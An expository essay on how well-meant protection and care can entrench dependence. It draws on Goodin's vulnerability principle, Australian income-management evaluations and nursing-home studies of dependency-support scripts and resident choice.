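# Protection that entrenches dependence, and the duty to foster independence

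## What are vulnerability, dependence and independence?

People who protect or care for someone can leave that person less able to manage without them. Parents, spouses, nurses, teachers and welfare offices do this, often while meaning well and meeting a real need. The result is entrenched dependence, which the help itself prolongs or deepens. Philosophers of vulnerability have asked who owes protection to whom. Care ethicists, who put caring relationships at the centre of morality, have asked what good care aims at, and disabled activists have disputed what independence is. These writers share a few terms but do not all use them in the same way, so it helps to explain them through one case.

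Suppose Ruth, who is seventy, has a stroke that weakens her right arm and leaves her unable to follow a column of figures. Her husband Martin now dresses her, cooks, and runs the bank account, which had always been her job. In the first weeks she can do none of this herself, and without him she would go hungry and the bills would go unpaid.

### Vulnerability, dependence and reliance

A person is vulnerable when their interests can be harmed, and in that sense everyone is vulnerable. Fineman (2024), in *Understanding the Duty to Care*, starts from the fact that physical and social changes can damage our bodies at any time. She wants a "vulnerable subject" of this kind to replace the self-governing individual of liberal theory. People also call someone vulnerable when they are more exposed to harm than others. Anyone could have a stroke, but Ruth has had one and now has pressing needs that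 she cannot meet alone. Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds (2012), in *Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability*, argued that a good theory must cover both kinds of vulnerability. If everyone counts as vulnerable in the same way, the word no longer helps anyone decide whose needs come first.

The political philosopher Robert Goodin thought that any claim of vulnerability is incomplete until it specifies what someone is vulnerable to, and to whom. (*The Vulnerability Principle*, an essay on the blog Ethics of Global Responsibility, quotes the passage.) Ruth is vulnerable to hunger and to falls. She is also vulnerable to Martin, because whether she eats tonight depends on what he does. He could harm her by spending her savings or, just as badly, by not coming home.

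Dependence is narrower than vulnerability, since a pedestrian is vulnerable to a drunk driver without needing anything from him. Ruth depends on Martin when she needs something he supplies and cannot readily provide it for herself or get it elsewhere. Goodin noted that the harm to fear in dependence comes from what other people fail to do.

How much does she depend on him? The sociologist Richard Emerson tied the degree of dependence to two quantities. According to Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, A's dependence on B rises with A's investment in goals that B can help or hinder, and falls as those goals become easier to reach without B, counting what the alternatives cost. He left the exact function open as a matter for empirical work. Ruth badly wants to be clean and fed, and a paid carer would swallow most of her pension, so her dependence on Martin is high. A cheap and decent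 home-help service in the town would leave her need for help exactly as it was and make her a good deal less dependent on her husband. Emerson then identified power with the other party's dependence:

$$P_{AB} = D_{BA}$$

Martin's power over Ruth equals her dependence on him. Emerson used "power" to mean the amount of resistance Martin could overcome if he made a demand, so Martin can have power over Ruth even if he never makes one.

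Reliance is the use of another person's help, whether or not one could manage without it. By the third month Ruth's arm is stronger. She could dress herself in twenty minutes, with some frustration, but Martin can do it in four and they have a physiotherapy appointment to get to, so he carries on. She is now relying on him for something she could do herself. A year after the stroke, she has not fastened a button in months and her fingers have stiffened. Her bank has moved to an app she has never opened, and the neighbour who used to offer help no longer does. If Martin went away for a week, she could not cope. Her reliance has become dependence, partly because she can do less and partly because she has fewer other people to turn to.

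The philosopher Diemut Bubeck made a related distinction between care and service. Care meets a need that the person cannot possibly meet herself, while service meets one that she could, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* explains. By that definition, Martin was caring for Ruth at first but was doing her a service by the third month. A year on, he is caring for her again because she can't meet the need herself, and the stroke is only part of the reason.

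### Two senses of independence

People mean two different things when they say they hope Ruth will get her independence back. One is self-sufficiency, or managing without help. The other is control, or deciding how to live, including what help to get and how to receive it. The disability movement has long pressed for the second meaning. For instance, the Independent Living Institute reproduces a British definition of independent living as "having choices about who helps you and the ways they help".

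Ruth could have control without self-sufficiency. If her arm never recovered, she could hire an assistant to do almost everything she used to do with her own hands. She would still decide what time the assistant came, what they cooked and which bills they paid first, and she would replace anyone who talked over her.

Ruth could also be self-sufficient without having control. After a full physical recovery, she might dress, cook and shop unaided while Martin keeps the accounts to himself, decides that they will sell the house, and tells her friends that she is too tired for visitors. An occupational therapist using a checklist of daily tasks would give her the highest score.

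So a gain in one sense need not bring a gain in the other, and can even bring a loss. Ruth might spend her whole morning getting dressed unaided and then have no energy for what she had planned to do. A useful third term is capacity, which means what a person can do or decide with the support she can count on. A rail by the bath, or a nurse who reliably comes on Tuesdays, adds to Ruth's capacity, even though a strict test of self-sufficiency would not count the nurse's help. Unreliable support adds much less because she cannot plan around it.

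### Goodin's principle

On Goodin's view in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), Martin owes Ruth something because she is vulnerable to him, and his wedding vows are not the basic reason. As Rogers and colleagues report his principle, people have an obligation to prevent harm to those who are especially vulnerable to their actions and choices, or to protect those people's interests. Such an obligation is a protective duty, and it holds whether or not anyone chose the relationship.

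Goodin started from special responsibilities that nearly everyone accepts, such as those of parents to children and of doctors to patients. The standard explanation is voluntarism, the view that people take on such duties themselves, much as they do when they make a promise. The blog post *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism* follows his argument that consent is neither necessary nor sufficient for many of these duties. *The Stranger Ethic* treats the Good Samaritan's duty as one that arises without consent, because he had agreed to nothing before he came upon the injured man. Somebody has to look after an infant, and societies usually pick the biological parents. Whoever gets the job, Goodin wrote in a passage reproduced in *Parental Responsibility*, the responsibilities "flow fundamentally from the child's special vulnerabilities". In all these cases, one person's interests depend on what another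 does. If this dependence creates the duty, it does so wherever it occurs, including between people who have no tie of family, friendship or contract. This is how Goodin got from the obligations of parents to a defence of the welfare state.

The same reasoning explains how much a person owes. *Parental vulnerability* (Lotz, 2017) summarises Goodin's view that one person is more vulnerable to another the more control the other has over outcomes that affect her and the more she stands to lose, and that the other's responsibility grows with her vulnerability. The reasoning also helps to settle who is responsible, because Goodin put weight on a person's special ability to help. If a passenger stops breathing on an aeroplane, the duty to help falls on a nurse before it falls on a philosopher.

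Critics have doubted that vulnerability alone can ground all of these duties. In *Defending the Welfare State* (Obler and Goodin 1986), an exchange with Goodin, Jeffrey Obler disputed the claim that duties to needy strangers have the same source as duties to family. *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism* similarly concludes that children's vulnerability may explain why adults must protect them without explaining why a particular adult must protect a particular child, and that a mixed account may fit the cases better. The objection that matters most for Ruth concerns how her vulnerability arose. Goodin held that it makes no difference how a person came to be vulnerable, since the duty rests on her need and the other's ability to meet it. Rogers and colleagues disagree, siding with the philosopher Eva Feder Kittay, who holds that the cause of the vulnerability affects what kind of response is right.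 They seem to be right. If Ruth cannot dress herself partly because Martin has dressed her every day for a year, it would be strange to say that his part in it has no bearing on what he should do next. Still, Ruth's case needs only the modest principle that one person's vulnerability to another can ground a duty the other never agreed to, and that principle survives these objections.

### When dependence is objectionable

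Dependence is not a harm in itself. A short-sighted woman who cannot drive without glasses depends on them, but she can buy a pair from any of several opticians, none of them can take it back on a whim, and she drives where she likes. Infants depend on adults for everything. Kittay calls this "inevitable dependency", and Lotz adopts the phrase. A patient on the operating table depends entirely on her surgeon. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation*, a surgeon who saves her life for a reasonable fee does not exploit her, even though she would not have agreed to the operation had her life not been in danger.

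No one could get rid of dependence altogether. Goodin called total independence "an illusory ideal", and Cockburn (2021) argues in *Varieties of economic dependence* that political choices about dependence are often choices between kinds of dependence. On his account, someone who leaves state benefits for a job stops depending on public redistribution and starts depending on employers' decisions.

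Some dependence is objectionable. It can be so because the dependent person has no other supplier, because the supplier has discretion over what to provide, because the person loses the ability to provide for themselves, or because they lose their say in the arrangement.

Goodin argued that four conditions must all hold before anyone can exploit a dependency, that is, take unfair advantage of it. The relationship must be unequal, the weaker party must need a resource, she must be able to get it only from one particular supplier, and that supplier must have discretion over whether she gets it. Almost all care involves inequality and need, but reliance on a single supplier and the supplier's discretion vary, and people can change them.

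The lack of another supplier matters because it means customers can't threaten to leave. A hardware shop can double the price of a snow shovel from $15 to $30 in a blizzard because its customers have nowhere else to go. Even if they are better off with the shovel than without it, the price may be unfair.

Discretion matters because it makes the supply of something a person needs a favour. Ruth has a right to the pension paid into her account each month, but if Martin controls the account, she gets spending money only when he remembers, or when he approves of what she wants it for. Goodin (1985), in *Self-Reliance Versus the Welfare State*, used this contrast to argue against politicians who wanted people to rely less on the state. He said that "self-reliance" in practice meant relying on families, who necessarily have discretion over the resources people need, whereas officials administering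 a legal right need not. Cockburn finds the same problem in Universal Credit, a British benefit that the state pays to only one person in each household. This has raised fears that the recipient may abuse the power it brings.

These two features make exploitation possible without making it inevitable. Lotz argues that young children meet Goodin's conditions more fully than philosophers have appreciated, and young children cannot leave either, yet a loving parent does not exploit them. Martin does not exploit Ruth either. He is tired and gains very little from this. Goodin's conditions describe the danger Ruth would be in if her husband were a worse man, but they leave out what is happening to her even though he is a good one.

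Ruth can do less than she otherwise could, and she decides less. Losing an ability is not always a misfortune. Few people who buy their bread mind that they have forgotten how to bake it, because bread is easy to buy and their dignity doesn't depend on baking it. Ruth's loss is different because she never chose it and it makes her need someone every morning for the rest of her life. Losing an ability is also separate from losing a say in decisions, since a person who loses the use of both hands can still tell others what she wants done. Ruth eats at six because Martin cooks at six, and he has stopped asking her which bills to pay. Rogers and colleagues found a sense of lost control or powerlessness in every kind of vulnerability they distinguished, and they criticized Goodin's principle on this point. They argued that a duty to protect people doesn't in itself include a duty to support their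 agency, and that on its own it can license paternalism, the overriding or steering of a person's choice for her own good.

Martin does everything that a protective duty seems to require. Every morning he prevents falls and missed meals, but he also takes away Ruth's practice at dressing, so she needs him a little more. This makes her more vulnerable to him, which on Goodin's account increases his duty to her. He responds with more of the same help, so he can meet her need fully and kindly while perpetuating it. Goodin did allow that a person's interests might include autonomy and self-respect, and on that reading Martin is failing to protect some of what he ought to protect. But Goodin did not work out what a protector should do when those interests conflict with safety. Rogers and colleagues call the new vulnerability that well-meant protection can produce "pathogenic vulnerability".

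## How can protecting people leave them more vulnerable?

"Pathogenic vulnerability" is one term in a taxonomy that Rogers and colleagues built to sort vulnerabilities by source. Inherent vulnerability comes from having a body, needs and feelings, and from living among other people. Everybody has some, though a newborn has far more than a healthy adult. Situational vulnerability comes from circumstances. A family that loses its home in a flood may recover within weeks if it has insurance and government help, and may never recover if it has neither. Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds (2013) added in the philosophy collection *Vulnerability* that each kind can increase the other. Long unemployment can ruin a man's health, and a woman with a cognitive disability is more likely to have trouble finding work or keeping a home.

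Both kinds of vulnerability can be dispositional, meaning potential, or occurrent, meaning that somebody has to deal with them now. Any woman who could become pregnant is dispositionally vulnerable to dangerous complications in childbirth. Whether a particular pregnant woman is occurrently vulnerable depends on her health, her income and how far she lives from a hospital. Ruth's weak arm makes her inherently vulnerable, and her bank's move to an app makes her situationally vulnerable. Her need for someone to dress her is occurrent, while her risk of going hungry without Martin is dispositional as long as he stays at home.

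Pathogenic vulnerability can come from abuse and injustice as well as from well-meant help that backfires. For instance, a carer may use his position to assault a woman with a cognitive disability who needs daily care. Rogers and colleagues group abuse with backfiring help because both undermine people's agency, their ability to act and decide for themselves, or leave them feeling more powerless than the original trouble did. In her chapter of the collection, Mackenzie imagines Ali, an asylum seeker who has fled political persecution. The country where he sought safety locks him in a detention centre, where uncertainty and isolation put him at risk of mental illness.

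### Protection without agency

Goodin's principle does not require protectors to support agency, so Rogers and colleagues feared that it would license the kind of paternalism they had seen in medical research. The Belmont Report, a set of American ethical guidelines from 1979, named several groups as vulnerable, including racial minorities, the very sick and people in institutions. Researchers can protect vulnerable people by keeping them out of studies, but if they leave out pregnant women, children or the elderly, doctors learn less about which medicines are safe for those patients. The patients avoid the risks of a trial but get worse treatment when they fall ill.

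Goodin has a good reply, because he thought vulnerabilities could be changed. In passages that Mackenzie and colleagues quote, he wrote that social arrangements help to create or sustain every dependency, that "none is wholly natural", and that we should eliminate the "morally unacceptable" ones. By that standard, a protector who leaves someone needing more protection has failed. Mackenzie herself uses the passage on "morally unacceptable" dependencies to explain pathogenic vulnerability, so she and Goodin are closer than the criticism suggests.

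This reply deals with the medical case, because excluding pregnant women from research damages the very health it was supposed to protect. It is less convincing where protection works. Suppose a government stops a man's relatives from pestering him for money by taking permanent control of his income, and always pays his bills on time. Goodin could object only by counting the man's loss of control as a harm to his interests and weighing it against the pestering. Rogers and colleagues instead treat respect for autonomy as a separate obligation that protectors must balance against the duty to protect. They don't explain how to balance the two either, but on their view a protector who has prevented every other harm may still have wronged the man.

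Mackenzie thinks the conflict between protecting people and respecting their autonomy mostly disappears once we understand autonomy properly. On the view called relational autonomy, people develop the ability to run their own lives through relationships and social support, and they need that support to keep it. If this view is right, supporting someone need not conflict with respecting their autonomy, and duties of protection should aim to foster autonomy whenever possible.

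Kittay's point about how a vulnerability arose applies to both who should help and what kind of help is right, because that history can make it unfair to hold a particular person responsible. Rogers and colleagues thought this mattered especially in social policy, and their main example shows why.

### The Northern Territory intervention

In 2007 the government of Australia's Northern Territory published the report of an inquiry by Wild and Anderson into the sexual abuse of children in remote Aboriginal communities. Wild and Anderson discussed children's physical vulnerability, the communities' poverty, and their distance from police and counselling services. They also recorded that many Aboriginal people blamed colonisation. Residents had reason to be wary of state protection, since under a 1910 law an official called the Protector of Aborigines could take charge of Aboriginal children.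 Wild and Anderson recommended measures against abuse and stressed that local people should take part in them.

The national government, led by John Howard, treated the matter as an emergency and passed or amended five laws. It sent more police, restricted alcohol and pornography, and offered children health checks, which it had first announced as compulsory. It also introduced income management, which held back part of a person's welfare payment, usually half, so that they could not spend it on things like alcohol or gambling. According to *Evaluating New Income Management in the Northern Territory* (Bray, Gray and colleagues, 2014), the government applied this to everyone on welfare payments in 73 communities and 10 town camps, however well they handled their money. Because nearly all of them were Indigenous, the government had to suspend parts of the Racial Discrimination Act.

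Some communities welcomed some of these measures, but an official review board reported "intense hurt and anger" at being singled out by race, and found that resistance had made the measures less effective. The Australian Indigenous Doctors' Association reported in 2010 that the intervention had little in common with what the inquiry had proposed. Rogers and colleagues concluded that it had brought more resources to many communities while exposing their members to legal penalties and official intrusion that other Australians did not face. They saw little evidence that the gains in child safety justified these burdens.

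On Goodin's principle, the national government had a duty to help because it was able to. Governments had also dispossessed these people and put their children in an official's charge. Given Kittay's point, that history was a reason both to help them and to let them decide how.

### Did income management make people more dependent?

In 2010 the government replaced the original scheme with New Income Management, which covered the whole Territory and allowed people to apply for exemptions. It also restored the Racial Discrimination Act. The minister responsible told Parliament that the government wanted to help people "move up and out of welfare dependence". Mackenzie requires protection to aim at autonomy, but the sponsors of a paternalistic scheme can declare the same aim. Whether a scheme meets the requirement therefore has to depend on how it works and whether the people in it have a say,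 not on its declared aims.

Bray and colleagues evaluated the new scheme between 2010 and 2014. They concluded that it had not met its objectives and that, for many people, it had increased dependence on the welfare system instead of building independence. This does not settle whether the 2007 scheme also increased dependence, although more than 60 per cent of the Indigenous people on income management at the end of 2013 had started under that earlier scheme.

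It is hard to show that any welfare scheme causes dependence. Help goes to people who already need it, and the neediest often get the most, so heavy users will look dependent even if the help did not make them so. For example, social workers judged 170 people especially vulnerable, often because others were taking their money or because they were neglecting themselves, and placed them on income management. Few of these people ever left, and about 30 per cent of the exits were deaths, but these figures do not show that income management had made them dependent. The entry rules create the same problem in the largest part of the scheme. Adults were placed on it because they had been on welfare for more than 12 of the previous 24 months, so their long spells on welfare began before income management could have caused them.

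Bray and colleagues dealt with this by surveying people on the scheme and a comparison group of welfare recipients elsewhere, once in 2011 and again in 2013. They then compared how much each group had changed:

$$\text{effect} = (Y^{M}_{\text{after}} - Y^{M}_{\text{before}}) - (Y^{C}_{\text{after}} - Y^{C}_{\text{before}})$$

$Y$ is an outcome such as a score for managing money, $M$ is the income-managed group and $C$ is the comparison group. If the managed group's score rose by three points and the comparison group's by two, the estimated effect would be one point. This method cancels out any permanent difference in need between the groups. It assumes that both groups would have changed at the same rate without income management, which is doubtful here because governments were also changing housing, health and alcohol policy in the Territory. Some of the "before" figures also came from people's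 memories.

The compulsory scheme's estimated effect on Indigenous participants' combined score for financial management was −0.012, not statistically distinguishable from zero. Relative to the comparison group, they became no less likely to run out of money for food. Sales records from community shops showed no rise in the share of spending on fruit and vegetables. The government had offered a savings bonus to people who took a money-management course, but by mid-2013 only 31 of the roughly 29,450 people who had been on the compulsory measures had received one. This is good evidence that the scheme failed to build financial skills, though there is no sign in the near-zero estimate that it destroyed them.

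The claim that income management made people more dependent rests on weaker evidence. Among people on the compulsory scheme who wanted to stay, over half said it was easier to be income managed, and about a quarter said their main reason was being used to it. Staff of local services who dealt with the scheme also felt it had increased dependency on government. This is evidence of reliance, because people used the help and liked having it, but it does not show that people who once managed their own money no longer could. Bray and colleagues also treat a wish to stay on income management as a wish to stay on welfare, but a person might like the card and still take a job if one came up.

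Support for the scheme may have grown over time. Alice Springs News's *Income management a lot of pain for little gain* (2012) quotes the evaluators' first report, in which just over a third of Indigenous people on the compulsory scheme wanted to stay on it. The figure in the final report was 45.4 per cent. People may have become used to the scheme, as a theory of entrenched dependence would predict, or some who hated it may have managed to get off. The survey sample was not purely representative, so the rise may also mean very little.

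The people who had left the scheme might tell us more, because they were managing without it. Of the Indigenous people in this group, 44.2 per cent agreed that it had taught them to manage money better, though only 5.8 per cent agreed strongly. That counts somewhat against the idea that income management generally left people helpless, but those who left may have been the most capable to begin with. Australia's Department of Social Services called the research findings "mixed". That is true of the findings on whether people liked the scheme, but the findings on whether it achieved its aims are mostly negative.

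### How institutions prolong dependence

A policy can entrench dependence without weakening anyone's skills. People on income management spent most of their restricted money using the BasicsCard, a payment card that worked only at approved shops and did not allow cash withdrawals. Specialist phone and electronics shops could not get approval, and some private landlords wanted cash. More than a third of those surveyed by Bray and colleagues said they had paid more for something because they had to use the card, and almost 60 per cent had been unable to buy something. In Emerson's terms, the scheme made these people more dependent by taking away alternatives, even if they could budget well.

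For others, the BasicsCard was a free alternative to banking, which is often expensive in remote communities. Some of the attachment to income management probably came from wanting a cheap bank account, which a government could provide without controlling what anyone buys.

Labelling a group as incompetent can also prolong its dependence. Rogers and colleagues argued that suspending the Racial Discrimination Act had this effect on Aboriginal people, whatever the government intended. Ford, De Togni and colleagues (2023), in *How and why to use 'vulnerability'*, describe a similar pattern identified in anticolonial scholarship, in which authorities classify people as a vulnerable population, come to see them as unable to act for themselves, and subject them to further control. Those people then have fewer chances to show that the label is wrong.

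On paper, parents could leave income management if they passed a test of financial vulnerability and proved that their children had health checks and attended school. To apply, they had to gather the records and deal with a central office by telephone, and some had difficulty getting an interpreter. Bray and colleagues estimated that non-Indigenous parents in Darwin and Alice Springs had a 74.3 per cent chance of applying and that 80.2 per cent of those applications succeeded. For Indigenous parents outside those towns, the figures were 25.3 and 18.4 per cent. Multiplying each pair gives about 60 exemptions per hundred parents in the first group and about 5 in the second. Some of that gap may reflect differences in children's school attendance or health care. But parents who could not get through the process stayed on the scheme whether or not they needed it.

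Officials who exclude people from decisions also lose information that only those people have. A resident could have told them early on that her landlord took cash. Rogers and colleagues recommend involving people in designing the help they receive, both out of respect and because such help is more likely to restore their agency.

Helpers may also gain from being needed. The 2007 scheme directed part of people's income to licensed community stores, whose customers could not then easily shop elsewhere. Under the later scheme, some shops charged BasicsCard users extra or required a minimum purchase. Income management cost about $100 million a year, and organisations that receive such money have a reason to want it to continue. But Bray and colleagues do not accuse anyone of keeping people on the scheme for their own gain, and a bad policy can last for years simply because its supporters believe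 in it.

Protection makes people dependent and less free when someone has to keep supplying it and can attach conditions to it, as governments do with welfare payments. Wendy Brown, a political theorist whom Ford and colleagues cite, holds that protection of any sort always brings some dependence and unfreedom. That is too strong, because a vaccine can protect a child from a disease for life without making her depend on the nurse who gave it.

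### Disability insurance and unpaid carers

Rogers and colleagues contrasted the intervention with a 2011 disability insurance plan from the Productivity Commission, an Australian government advisory body. At the time, support for disabled people varied by state, and some people had to prove that somebody was at fault for their injury to get compensation. The commission proposed a national scheme that would base support on how a disability affected a person's life, and separate no-fault insurance for catastrophic injuries. It wanted disabled people to have more choice over their support and to take a larger part in society.

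Rogers and colleagues praised the commission for proposing support regardless of how a disability arose, yet they criticized Goodin for ignoring how vulnerabilities arise. The two positions are compatible if they answer different questions. A man who lost his legs in a car crash needs a wheelchair just as much if he was the careless driver, so the cause should not decide whether he gets one. The cause does matter to what a particular helper owes him, because someone who injured him owes him an apology and repair that a passing stranger does not.

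They found one serious fault in the plan. The plan called unpaid help from relatives "natural supports", and assessors would consider what relatives could "reasonably and willingly" provide before deciding how much support to fund. Suppose a disabled woman needs thirty hours of help a week and the assessor expects her mother to provide twenty. The scheme would pay for ten. If the mother falls ill or loses patience, her daughter has no one else to cover those twenty hours, so she goes without help or puts up with bad treatment. The mother may also have to give up her job to provide the care. The commission itself had noted that unpaid carers suffer from ill health and depression, bear heavy costs, and are less likely to have paid work.

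Kittay's remedy for this kind of problem was to support carers as well. She argued that society owes them this because looking after a dependent person makes the carer dependent on others in turn. Mackenzie and colleagues report that she called this arrangement *doulia*. In the example, it could mean paying the mother or giving her regular time off. Paying for more outside help would also give the daughter someone else to turn to.

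### A kind of vulnerability or a judgment about its cause?

Rogers and colleagues called the carers' situation pathogenic vulnerability, but it is not obvious that the plan would have made carers worse off. Most were already doing the work unpaid, and even ten funded hours would be better than none. The term clearly fits carers who stood to lose existing financial support, a possibility Rogers and colleagues mention in a note. For the rest, the complaint is that the plan left an old injustice in place. A claim that a policy worsened a vulnerability needs to specify a comparison, because the answer may differ depending on whether the policy is compared with no policy, the previous policy or a fair one.

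Pathogenic vulnerability may also not be a distinct kind. In 2012 Rogers and colleagues listed it as a third kind alongside inherent and situational vulnerability, but in the later collection Mackenzie and colleagues made it a subset of situational vulnerability. The later classification seems better. Ali's risk of depression in a detention centre might be the same as that of a sailor stranded alone on an island. Calling Ali's vulnerability pathogenic adds that people produced it through injustice, which is a claim about its cause and a moral judgment on that cause.

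Loss of agency does not distinguish pathogenic vulnerability from other kinds very well either, since an ordinary illness can make a person feel powerless. And some protection backfires without reducing anybody's agency. If engineers build a sea wall that sends floodwater into the next village, the villagers are more vulnerable, but they can decide as much about their own lives as before. This is still pathogenic vulnerability under the part of the definition that covers help that backfires.

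Armstrong (2017), in *An Extrinsic Dispositional Account of Vulnerability*, raises a more basic problem for the taxonomy. Philosophers use "vulnerability" both for something that every human being necessarily has and for something that depends on circumstances, and Armstrong argues that sorting vulnerabilities by source does not explain how one concept can cover both. The division between dispositional and occurrent vulnerability is also unclear. Mackenzie defines an occurrent vulnerability as one that puts a person at imminent risk of harm, but then calls Ali's vulnerability to mental illness occurrent if he is already ill, in which case the harm has happened.

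These are good reasons not to treat the taxonomy as a finished theory. The idea of pathogenic vulnerability is still useful for deciding what to do, because the right remedy depends on the cause. If a woman cannot pay her rent because she gambles her income away, controlling part of that income might help her. If she cannot pay it because her landlord wants cash and the government has put her money on a card, more control would make things worse, and the government should give her cash.

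## When does help weaken the person helped, and when does it strengthen them?

Income management kept some people dependent through rules and payment cards, regardless of what they could do for themselves. Martin's help, by contrast, affects Ruth's abilities. She may lose the ability to dress herself because she never practises, or she may take his help as a sign that she can no longer do it. If he sits and talks with her while she struggles and leaves the room once she is coping, he also gives her a reason to struggle. Researchers have looked for all of these effects, mostly in hospitals and nursing homes, where staff help many people with the same tasks every morning.

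### Losing practice

Creditor (1993) warned in *Hazards of Hospitalization of the Elderly* that many older patients lose everyday abilities in hospital even when doctors successfully treat the condition that brought them in. Palmer, in *Acute hospital care of the elderly*, estimated that 25 to 60 per cent of older patients are at risk of losing some physical independence. Lying in bed is a likely cause. Nursing homes have the same problem, because residents spend most of the day sitting or lying down whatever kind of care they are there for, according to *Process-evaluation alongside a cluster-randomized trial examining the effectiveness of the 'SELF-program'* (2026).

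These figures can't show how much of the decline comes from disuse. Palmer blamed the hospital environment, but also frailty, cognitive impairment and the severity of the illness, and the sickest patients stay in bed longest.

An American teaching hospital ran a better test, randomly assigning 651 patients aged 70 or over to usual care or to a special unit. The unit had handrails, uncluttered hallways and large clocks, and its staff followed protocols for keeping patients active in their own care. Patients from the unit were better at basic daily activities when they left, and 14 per cent of them went to long-term care institutions, compared with 22 per cent of those given usual care. Among patients who went home, about a tenth of each group entered an institution within the next three months, so the unit did not just delay the move by a few weeks. The trial is good evidence that hospitals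 can prevent some loss of ability. It is weaker evidence that practice at self-care was the reason, because the unit's doctors also reviewed treatments for side effects and its staff planned each patient's return home.

### Taking help as a sign of incompetence

If Martin takes the shirt from Ruth before she has tried a button, she may guess that he thinks she can't manage it, and she may come to agree. Graham and Barker (1990), in *The Down Side of Help*, showed children a film in which a teacher helped one of two boys with arithmetic, though he had not asked for help. School-age children tended to make a similar inference, judging the helped boy less able. But they were judging someone else, and people know more about their own abilities than about a stranger's.

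In *Induced Disability in Nursing Home Patients*, Avorn and Langer (1982) randomly assigned 72 nursing-home residents to three groups. One group worked on a simple jigsaw puzzle over several short sessions while a researcher encouraged them. A second group did so while the researcher helped them place the pieces, and a third had no sessions. When the residents later did a puzzle alone, those who had only been encouraged had improved, and those who had been helped had got worse.

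Practice could explain the improvement, but it explains the decline less well, since few people do enough jigsaws to get out of practice within a few weeks. The helped residents may have concluded that the task was beyond them, or just got used to waiting for the next piece. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. It also had only about two dozen people in each group, and a puzzle matters much less than being able to use the toilet. Still, it shows that help can do harm quickly, even when the helper is friendly and the task is easy.

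### Rewarding dependence

Margaret Baltes, a psychologist of ageing, suspected that nursing-home staff were teaching residents to be dependent. Psychologists call a response "reinforcement" if it makes the behaviour it follows more likely to recur. A nurse's company might well reinforce a lonely resident's dependence, because a resident who needs dressing gets more company than one who dresses herself.

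For *Etiology of dependence in older nursing home residents during morning care* (1980), Barton, Baltes and Orzech watched 17 staff and 36 residents for 23 days and recorded 1,428 actions in the order they occurred, 865 by staff and 563 by residents. When residents acted dependently, such as by waiting for a nurse to wash them, staff usually helped. When residents did something for themselves, staff were still more likely to encourage dependence than independence. For instance, a nurse might take the flannel from a woman who had started washing her own face.

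In *On the social ecology of dependence and independence* (1983), Baltes and others repeated the work with 40 residents, observing them for 14 days on each of three occasions three months apart. Staff again steadily supported dependent self-care. They showed no consistent response to independent self-care, so in this sample they ignored independence instead of undermining it. Baltes and her colleague Hans-Werner Wahl later called the general pattern a "dependency-support script", a routine that both sides follow without much thought.

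The staff may have been right to give some of this help, as a nurse is when she helps a woman who can't lift her arm. But more recent Dutch observations count against need as a complete explanation. Hoek, Verbeek and colleagues (2019), in *The Support of Autonomy for Nursing Home Residents with Dementia*, made 1,815 structured observations of morning care for 55 residents and found that staff took over tasks regardless of how capable each resident was of making choices.

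*The distinctiveness of human aging II* (2026) describes the work on dependency-support scripts as "strong empirical evidence" and adds that staff may create needs that residents did not have. The evidence is strong that staff follow these scripts but weaker that this makes residents more dependent, and two of Baltes's own results do not fit that claim well. In the 1980 study, independent behaviour was the most common thing residents did, although staff hardly ever rewarded it. Barton and colleagues suggested that residents found it rewarding in itself or that other people encouraged it. In the 1983 study, residents' behaviour was stable from one occasion to the next, and those who had lived in the home for years behaved much like recent arrivals. If staff were steadily training people into dependence, the long-stay residents should have been more dependent. The damage might happen in the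 first weeks, or the most dependent residents might have died, but neither possibility is evidence for the theory.

Changing what staff do tests this more directly. Baltes, Neumann and Zank (1994), in *Maintenance and Rehabilitation of Independence in Old Age*, taught nursing staff to notice and support what residents did for themselves. Afterwards, compared with an untrained group, these staff supported independent behaviour more often and their residents did more for themselves. So at least some of the dependence was reversible. But the residents may not have regained any ability, since a woman who could always wash her face will do it more often once the nurse stops doing it for her.

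A larger trial, by Willingale, Brown, Arroll and other New Zealand researchers, was less encouraging. It included 682 people in 41 care homes for residents with fairly low needs. In some homes, a nurse set a goal with each resident and built a programme of everyday activities around it, which care assistants then reinforced. In the others, residents had social visits, which made it less likely that any benefit of the programme came merely from extra attention. A year later, the programme had made no difference overall. Residents with normal cognition may have kept somewhat more physical function, but the programme made depression more likely among those with impaired cognition.

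A home's philosophy of care seems to have little effect on how staff and residents respond to each other. *Behavior sequences of long term care residents* reports 256 mealtime observations of 64 residents in nursing homes and assisted living facilities. The two types of facility professed different philosophies, but staff and residents responded to each other in the same ways in both.

Staff can also find it hard to support independence. Chen, Cheng and colleagues interviewed 12 nursing assistants in Hunan, China, for *Behavioral choices and enabling conditions for implementing independence-supportive care among nursing assistants* (2026). The assistants had no standard training in supporting independence, and care plans often made little use of residents' assessments. Some residents also expected staff to do things for them. A nursing assistant who stands back while such a resident struggles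 with a sock may look lazy to him and his family.

### Choice and a house plant

In the most famous experiment in this field, described in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976), Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin gave nursing-home residents more to decide. An administrator told residents on one floor of a Connecticut nursing home that they were responsible for themselves, let them make choices, and gave each of them a plant to look after. The administrator told residents on another floor that the staff were responsible for them, and nurses watered their plants. Three weeks later, the first group was more alert and active and had a greater sense of well-being.

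*Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, in the World Database of Happiness, gives happiness scores for only 45 people, with 51 per cent not responding. The average score rose from 6.31 to 6.65 in the responsibility group and fell from 5.99 to 5.84 in the other group. The changes differed by 0.49 points, but the responsibility group started 0.32 points ahead.

Langer and Rodin picked two floors with similar residents and chose at random which floor got which treatment. Hall, in *Hotels and houseplants*, objects that one floor might have had more sunlight or kinder nurses. This is a serious problem, because anything that happened on only one floor during those weeks would look like an effect of the experiment. With only two floors, no statistical test can rule out such differences.

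Rodin and Langer went back eighteen months later and reported in 1977 that the benefits had lasted. The study became famous for the difference in death rates. Seven of the 47 people in the responsibility group had died, about 15 per cent, compared with 13 of the 44 in the other group, about 30 per cent. Rodin and Langer first gave this difference a z-score of 3.14, which would make it very unlikely to be due to chance. A year later they corrected the figure to 1.73 and asked for a "more cautious interpretation" of the deaths.

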